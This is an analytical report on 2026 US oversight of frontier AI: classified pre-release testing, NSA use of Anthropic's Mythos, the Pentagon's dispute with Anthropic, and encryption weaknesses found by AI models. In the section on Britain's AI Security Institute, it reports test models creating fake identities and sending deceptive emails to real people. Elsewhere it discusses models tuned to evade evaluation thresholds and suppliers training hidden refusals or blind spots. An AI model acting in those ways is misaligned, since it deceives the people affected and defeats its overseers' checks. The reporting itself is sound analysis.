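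The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, writes that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves. The government may therefore end up testing for much more than hacking ability, which is all the order's benchmark measures.

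Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Yet the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the plan is to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

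Members of the administration disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged model reviews, while Michael and Sacks fear that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, suggests that the sceptics had some influence on the task force's aims. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could have unintended consequences because the technology changes so fast. This is a fair objection to writing today's benchmark into law, but rules about deadlines, appeals or reports to Congress would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

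### Whether companies can refuse

Critics disagree about whether the scheme is voluntary. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and by August was describing a "de facto licensing regime". Each could be right about different companies, because the scheme could be optional for a small developer and close to compulsory for a large one.

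Government testing before release is already close to compulsory for Anthropic, because the Commerce Department could restore the export controls if the company broke its promise of early access. No other developer is known to have made such a deal, but all of them saw Anthropic lose its best models for more than two weeks.

The government can also put pressure on AI companies through its contracts. A presidential memorandum from June lets national security agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy objectives, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The memorandum concerns the agencies' use of AI, so refusing a test might not count as acting against those objectives, but a company with large government contracts would hesitate to risk losing them.

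Customers and courts could make the tests compulsory even without any threat from officials. Ropes & Gray explains that voluntary schemes tend to become the accepted standard of care once most of an industry joins. If all but one of the major developers submit their models, banks may refuse to buy from the one that does not. Its lawyers would also have to explain why it did not submit a model if criminals later used that model in an attack.

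A company that refused to take part and suffered no penalty would be a better test of the scheme, but no such case is publicly known. Refusal may be too risky, or companies may find the tests useful. The government can probably judge some hacking risks better than a developer can, and a developer can tell customers that its model passed.

Congress could make testing openly compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put frontier models under civilian oversight. Nolan reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That endorsement is compatible with Altman's position in June, because a company can accept a compulsory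 audit without giving the government a veto. A statute would impose more on companies than the order does, but it would also specify what officials may not do.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the basic difficulty that the same abilities help defenders and attackers. A realistic test of hacking ability is a collection of attacks. If it includes unpatched flaws or techniques that defeat real defences, publishing it would show attackers what works. Publishing detailed results would also show them which model to use for each kind of attack.

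Secrecy also keeps the test accurate. Public tasks can end up in the text that developers use to train new models, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could also adjust its model to score just below a published threshold.

These are good reasons to classify the tasks, but they don't explain why the government won't publish the framework, which it has not classified. De Mooy accepts that officials must hide some technical details, but wants them to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review and the criteria for early access. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with the government publishing the key lengths it controlled and keeping its assessment methods secret.

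AI has no equally good public measure of danger. Several laws and bills have relied on the amount of computing used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the United States. A developer knows this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing and further training can add new abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore suggests using a public number only to decide which models to examine, and secret tests to decide how dangerous they are.

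Secrecy harms developers first, because they can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and the order provides no appeal. Customers can't plan for a model's sudden withdrawal, and Congress can't check whether officials treat Anthropic the same as its competitors. Secrecy also protects officials from blame. If criminals misuse a model that the government has reviewed, nobody outside will know whether the testers missed the danger or saw it and said nothing.

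Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and publishes a good deal about the results. In its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute gave success rates, described the simulated networks and acknowledged that no defenders were watching. The reports showed how capable the models were without giving readers a method to copy. The institute has also reported problems with its own tests. Nolan reports that in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during testing. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, tried to trick software maintainers and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and is now building better controls.

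American testers could have similar accidents, and other laboratories could not learn from them without public reports. But the British example doesn't prove that American testers could publish everything, because the institute's scores don't decide whether a company may release a model. Developers would have more reason to manipulate a published American score if it could delay a launch.

The United States could publish more about its reviews of AI models without revealing any test. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with secrets at least as sensitive, and the government still has to report how many flaws it disclosed each year. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Such figures would show whether the government had rejected a model, so the public would not have to rely on an unattributed sentence in Axios.

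## Intelligence agencies' use of commercial models

The NSA uses commercial AI models. In spring 2026, reporters learned that it had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Most public information about the NSA's work with Mythos comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

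### The NSA's access to Mythos

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, published in April, was the first account. Two sources said the NSA was using the model, and one added that other parts of the Defense Department were too. One source said the agency was among the roughly 40 organisations with access, of which Anthropic had named only 12. Nobody explained how the NSA was using Mythos. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws, and the NSA, which has networks to protect, may have been doing the same. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, but the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute.

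Court records support part of this account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed that Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. But the judge relied on news reports for the NSA's use of the model.

At the end of April, Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model but CISA did not. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, therefore had it before CISA, which helps American hospitals and utilities defend theirs. The White House was still negotiating wider access, which may explain the gap.

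In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos for offensive operations. Its sources were "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping its staff use the model and adapting it to specialised tasks. The sources expected Mythos to help break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with any current operation.

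In *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, Curry (2026) infers from the reporting that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. "Explore" is a much weaker word than the "using" in the Tom's Hardware headline. Exploring can mean writing exploits on a test network, or having a model sort stolen files to see if the results are any good, neither of which requires breaking into a foreign computer.

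Two news organisations, each with its own sources, report that the NSA has Mythos, and one of them also reports offensive preparations. Many later articles repeat these reports without adding evidence. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation, but the agency would keep such an operation secret.

### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist published the quotation on 14 June, and a week later people on social media were claiming that the model had hacked the NSA.

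The article's author then said this was false. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reports his explanation that the break-ins happened in an authorised internal test, in which Mythos worked alongside other tools under specific simulated conditions.

Warner's statement is secondhand, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, a blog post that traces the quotation, found no incident report or technical bulletin behind it. The post says Warner spoke at a Senate hearing but cites no transcript. The original Economist article did not mention an authorised test, so that detail rests largely on the author's later explanation. An authorised test is still much more plausible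 than an attack, since the NSA already had the model and testing its own defences is part of its job.

Even if the quotation is accurate, outsiders don't know how much access Mythos started with, whether defenders were trying to stop it, or whether "almost all" meant the systems in the test or all of the government's classified systems. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos a starting point inside. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network once someone had given it access. Rudd may have seen a similar result on networks he had expected to be stronger.

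Neither the government nor Anthropic has publicly connected the test to the export order of 12 June, though a frightening test would have given officials a reason to keep the model from foreign spies. Tom's Hardware suggests that the test explains the order, and dates the test to 11 June, the day before. Other accounts give 11 June as the date of Warner's remark, and the test may have been weeks earlier. If so, the model was probably Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June.

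### Cyber Command's first AI budget

Cyber Command is the other likely user of such models. In 2026 it has dedicated funding for AI programmes for the first time, though Sabin's report does not give the amount. The command is spending the money on trials of commercial models and on infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's first chief AI officer, told Sabin that he wanted the strongest models regardless of politics or origin. He said his operators might want an "open-source made-in-China model". The command could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending anything to China, but the model's developer could have trained hidden behaviour into it.

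Novotny's job covers both attack and defence. He expects AI to speed up operations and process large amounts of intelligence. Asked about the danger of hitting hospitals or schools, he said that existing military rules cover it and that the command checks that models work as intended. The command is trying out different degrees of human oversight. He said it "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", but outsiders have no evidence for this beyond his statement.

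### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. By January 2026 the terms for Claude Gov permitted offensive cyber operations, which were never at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

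In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a product the first had treated as too dangerous to buy. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military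 contractor could do any business with the company.

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to deal with suppliers that an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage government systems. The Pentagon made its case against Anthropic in a four-page memo by its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither once the Pentagon had installed a model, and the government didn't dispute that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgements into a model before delivering it.

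The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude the company, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law used | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
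| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage, partly because they were still discussing work on Mythos with the company. The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

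The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude Anthropic's products from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November.

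Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the best argument for the Pentagon. He objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse a task. But the Pentagon could have avoided this problem by buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

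### Depending on an excluded supplier

The Pentagon kept dealing with Anthropic throughout the dispute. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in the first week of June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). At about the same time, the Financial Times reported on the engineers inside the NSA.

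The Pentagon could reasonably ban Claude from weapons systems and still let the NSA search for software flaws with Mythos. A model that helps choose military targets could do great harm by failing at the wrong moment, while an NSA analyst can test an exploit on a spare machine before anyone relies on it. The Pentagon would still have to worry that a disloyal supplier had trained the model to overlook certain flaws, because an analyst can't easily notice a flaw that the model never reports.

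But the Pentagon did not publicly make this distinction. In March its chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It is unclear whether the NSA received an exemption or still uses Mythos. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Allowing this would have been reckless if officials had feared that Claude would sabotage their systems.

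The NSA depends on Anthropic mostly for the next model. If the agency runs Mythos the way the Pentagon runs Claude Gov, Anthropic could not switch it off, and the NSA could keep using its copy even if the two cut all ties. But that copy would become steadily less useful for finding secret flaws as software makers and foreign agencies acquired equally good models. Cyber Command's ability to switch models reduces this risk, provided another supplier has a model nearly as good.

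### Who decides what happens to the flaw

Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos to examine a popular email server, and the model finds a flaw that the server's maker doesn't know about. The agency could use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's messages, or it could tell the maker. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), Anthropic's disclosure policy and the company's contract with the agency might each affect the choice.

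The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) almost certainly applies to flaws that an agency finds with a commercial AI model. Its charter requires agencies to submit any flaw that is new to the government and not publicly known, and the published rules make no exception for flaws found by software. This is an inference from general wording, since the charter dates from 2017 and no official appears to have said how it applies to AI.

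It is harder to say when the duty to submit a flaw to the review board begins. A model can report thousands of possible flaws in a few weeks, some of them false, and an agency can't check them all at once. If only a confirmed flaw counts as "discovered", the NSA could confirm the ones it wanted to use and leave the rest unread, so that neither the board nor the software's makers would learn of them. If every report counts, the board would receive far more than it could discuss at a monthly meeting.

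Another gap is that the charter treats a flaw as publicly known if the software's maker knows about it. Microsoft also has Mythos, and by August it had a long queue of serious bugs to fix. If the NSA found one of those bugs, it would not have to submit it for review and could use it until the patch came out. The agency might submit it anyway, since it may not know what is in the queue. But the longer makers take to fix the flaws their models find, the more flaws an agency can use without review.

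The exemption for flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement should not apply, because the NSA acquired a model and found the flaw itself. Whether it applies would be less clear if an Anthropic engineer found the flaw while working under a contract with secrecy terms. Those terms are not public.

Anthropic's disclosure deadlines cover the flaws that Anthropic reports. They don't appear to bind a customer that uses an Anthropic model to find a flaw, unless the customer's contract includes them. The NSA's contract seems unlikely to include them, because the Pentagon's terms for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, and an agency can't do much hacking if it must report every flaw within 90 days. But those terms were for Claude Gov, and the NSA may have agreed to different ones for Mythos.

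The court record establishes that Anthropic can't read the prompts Pentagon users give Claude Gov. A monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. If the NSA runs Mythos the same way, which is likely but unconfirmed, the company would not learn of the email server's flaw through the model.

Anthropic engineers working inside an intelligence agency might learn of a software flaw that the agency's staff find. The government can classify such a flaw, and an engineer who then warned the software's maker could face prosecution. An Anthropic employee might therefore know about a dangerous flaw in a Glasswing partner's product while the company could do nothing to help that partner. Nobody has reported such a case, but one could arise from work like the NSA's reported search of Microsoft's systems.

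Anthropic could try to close these gaps by contract, for example by requiring the NSA to submit every confirmed flaw for review. But a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's disputed "all lawful uses" wording without exceptions gives up the means to insist on disclosure, because the VEP is mostly policy and an agency that keeps a flaw secret generally breaks no law. In January Hegseth ordered that wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The department later accepted some safety clauses from OpenAI, so there may be some room to negotiate.

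### Offensive use and the incentive to delay patches

Supporters of offensive use argue that America's adversaries will use models like Mythos for hacking, and that the United States needs an early lead. The first claim is hard to dispute, since anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind. But an American exploit doesn't block a Chinese one. If both countries find a flaw in the same email server, American users remain exposed until it is patched.

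There are two better arguments for using the models. As others search for flaws with AI, they are likely to find the ones agencies keep secret sooner, so an agency that refused to use the models might soon have few left. And when an agency uses a model to exploit flaws that already have patches, it isn't hiding anything from the software's maker, and people who update their machines are no worse off.

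The main objection is that the NSA gains a stronger interest in software staying unpatched. An agency that secretly knows of a few dozen flaws loses one only when the software's maker happens to fix it. If a model gave the agency hundreds of flaws in common products, almost any large round of security updates would fix at least one of them. The agency would then have more reason to report flaws late, or to argue in the review board for a few more weeks of use.

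The NSA also has some influence over which defenders get new models, and when. Its director helps decide which models the government tests before release, and the government works with developers to choose the companies that get them early. During a test, which can last up to 30 days, the agency might have a model that most software makers lack, and could use it to find flaws in their software before they did. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has done this or has delayed anyone's access to help its own operations. But the agency would have a say in a delay that could benefit it, and the public can't see its reasons.

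The NSA can delay patches by keeping quiet about the flaws it finds, but it can't stop Microsoft or Apple from searching their own code with the same model. It also needs patches itself, because the military runs much of the same commercial software, and that need is urgent if Rudd's account of the test is accurate. Silence is most dangerous for users of products whose makers have no comparable model, since those makers are the least likely to find the flaws on their own.

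## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI companies

In the second half of 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which protects messages, payments and software updates. Anthropic and OpenAI reported some of these weaknesses privately to the US government. In December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to new encryption, without naming the methods at risk.

### Why encryption is a special case

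EternalBlue worked because programmers made a mistake in Windows, and Microsoft could correct it with one patch. If the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, an attacker can break the encryption in every product that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes.

Most online security starts with *public-key encryption*, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, an older method, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when only their product is known. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which has replaced RSA on much of the internet, adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. The result can be public, but the best published attack on a common 256-bit curve needs about 2^128 steps to recover the secret number. Both methods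 can also produce digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that nobody has proved these calculations must be hard to undo. A large enough quantum computer could undo both, although nobody has built one. *Post-quantum encryption* runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematics that should resist quantum computers too. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

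Replacing an encryption method takes years, because both ends of a connection must support the new one, and some old methods are built into bank cards, cars and satellites. SHA-1 is a method for fingerprinting files. Researchers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005 and a practical one in 2017, and NIST gave US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

A spy agency can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it has a method, and no later upgrade protects what it has already recorded. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's inequality, some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is how many years away an attack is. Suppose a foreign ministry must keep its cables secret for 25 years and needs three years to upgrade. An attack that first works 20 years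 from now would still expose cables sent today, five years too early. This problem affects signatures less, since a forgery in 2046 can't affect an update that someone installed in 2026.

### From private reports to a public warning

The conversations with the government began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

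Some of this work was public. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One targeted HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so they would have to be twice as long to give the same protection, according to CyberScoop. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers have agreed on a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

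The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that using the model cost roughly $100,000 per attack. The model did most of the research, while humans managed the project and checked the results. Anthropic showed the work to the government before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

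The next findings stayed secret. The New York Times reported on 7 December that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026)). The newspaper did not name its sources, and both companies responded only by pointing to an earlier joint statement, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*.

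VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and use it. He named no sources, did not date the request and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. If the request came before October, either at least one company continued some of the work or the request did not cover testing new models.

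By late November there were rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. A practical solution could undermine most encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack on lattices, the basis of the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed.

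In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and other sensitive government information, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agency said these discoveries and quantum computing together created "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." It urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Delay could expose secrets, raise costs and disrupt missions, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*.

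The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The statements are compatible if the NSA was mainly worried about secrets that must last for decades. A recording of military plans could still be valuable in 2040, by which time a shopper's card number will have expired.

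In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two AI developers, backed the government's call but set no deadline. The NSA had said only that the discoveries affected the security of some systems, but some of the press overstated the warning, including Tangermann (2026) in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

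Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He said it concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

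On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

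According to Barrett, the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI. The denial did not settle whether the agency had requested the pause, because officials who had asked for a pause in one branch of mathematics might honestly say they had not slowed AI in general.

### What the models found

The public record contains four separate results, which news reports have often confused.

| Target | Made public | Status of the target | Practical danger |
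|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK signatures | 28 July | Proposed standard, not in use | None to current systems |
| AES with fewer rounds | 28 July | Research version of a cipher in use | None to full AES |
| Lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 30 November | Current post-quantum standards | None in practice |
| Unnamed, reportedly a version of elliptic-curve cryptography | 2–5 December, without details | In use | None immediately, according to officials |

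Nobody has publicly shown that any company can read ordinary encrypted traffic. In cryptography, a weakness is any shortcut that beats the best known attack, and it may still be impractical. A method that reduced the work of attacking an elliptic curve from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would be a major discovery, but no existing computer could carry it out. A rich state could probably carry out an attack that took 2^70 steps. The public doesn't know how much work the new shortcut saves.

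According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the New York Times account suggests that the flaw can be exploited without a quantum computer, but only in a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. It is unclear whether the curves that protect most websites are affected. Bitcoin's signatures also rely on an elliptic curve, and the companies did not say whether that curve is safe.

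Outsiders can't check the claim either. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a July 2026 post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone could run the code against a weakened HAWK and see it recover keys within hours, but that a modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to confirm because nobody can run the attack in full. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if experts agree that it proves the right statement. For the secret findings, the public has the word of the two companies and of two governments. That is good evidence that something real exists, since Whitehouse had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't show how serious it is.

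### Whether post-quantum encryption is still safe

In the joint statement, the companies said their secret findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This does not contradict *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026), which had reported days earlier on Anthropic's lattice papers. Those papers concern the mathematics of the standards, but the companies called the secret findings unrelated to the papers.

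Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the lattice papers only slightly weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack needs a quantum computer, which a cryptographer at MIT said would have to be "larger than the Earth" (*Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption*, Inquisitr, 2026). Anthropic tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat to deployed systems.

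The advice to switch to the new standards therefore still makes sense, but it would be unwise to treat them as permanent. Mathematicians have studied RSA's underlying problem for much longer than they have studied lattices, and AI models found this first weakness within about two years of the standards' publication. *Hybrid encryption* is a sensible precaution. It combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker must break both. The French and German cyber agencies have recommended it for years. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a slower signature method that doesn't depend on lattices, so owners of critical systems have an alternative.

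Much of the web is already partly protected. Whitehouse told reporters that post-quantum encryption covers about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and install updates will get it automatically. The figure is probably this high because the few large companies that make browsers and run websites can upgrade millions of connections at once. Old industrial equipment and private government networks will take much longer to upgrade. Britain still expects organisations to upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, over three years after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish.

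### Earlier attempts to control cryptographic knowledge

American officials have tried to restrain cryptographic research before. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and his partners had applied to patent a cheap voice scrambler. The inventors faced prison if they discussed their work. Davida's university and the press protested, and the government lifted both orders within months.

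The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. A group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Researchers submitted papers, but the NSA seldom asked for changes and the practice faded.

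The reported pause is more like the voluntary scheme than the secrecy orders, since no known law or order required it. But a professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA with little risk, whereas Anthropic depends on the same government not to reimpose the export controls that took its best models offline in June. The agency also had to persuade only about three companies in 2026, rather than a whole academic field, and each company could order its own researchers to stop.

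An older and closer parallel dates from 1974, when IBM researchers designing DES, which became the American encryption standard, discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990. Secrecy gave the United States an advantage for about 16 years, while designers elsewhere kept making ciphers that the technique could break.

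Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which encryption keys are made, damaged trust in the NSA. The NSA promoted it, and NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict all the generator's later output from a short sample. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the agency had planted this backdoor, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

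Intruders adapted the backdoor for their own use, although it had looked like an ideal "nobody but us" weakness because only someone with the secret number could use it. The network equipment maker Juniper had built the generator into its firewalls, and in 2012 the intruders secretly replaced one of the generator's points with their own. They could then read traffic that the firewalls had encrypted, without needing to steal the NSA's secret number.

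### Suspicion of the NSA's curves

After Dual_EC_DRBG, many people became suspicious of the elliptic curves that the NSA had supplied for a standard adopted in 2000. A formula had produced each curve from a long number called a seed, and the agency never explained where the seeds came from. If it knew of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve.

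Even if the NSA chose the seeds honestly, the curves could have a weakness that nobody knew about in 2000. Anthropic and OpenAI described their secret findings as weaknesses of that kind, which have always existed in the underlying mathematics.

The NSA's record also makes people suspicious of its advice on post-quantum encryption, since it once promoted a weakened standard and is now urging everyone to adopt new ones quickly. Two facts weaken that suspicion. Mostly academic teams from several countries designed the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in a public competition where rivals tried to break each other's entries. Foreign governments can also read the NSA's warning and upgrade, which will make its own spying harder.

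### Delay or disclosure

The best argument for delaying publication is that a mathematical method of attack is easy to steal and hard to defend against. Model weights fill many disks, but a new attack might fit in a few pages. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods in November, every capable intelligence service could have started building on them, while most organisations would have needed years to upgrade. Neither the customary 90 days before disclosure nor the new limit of 30 would have been enough time.

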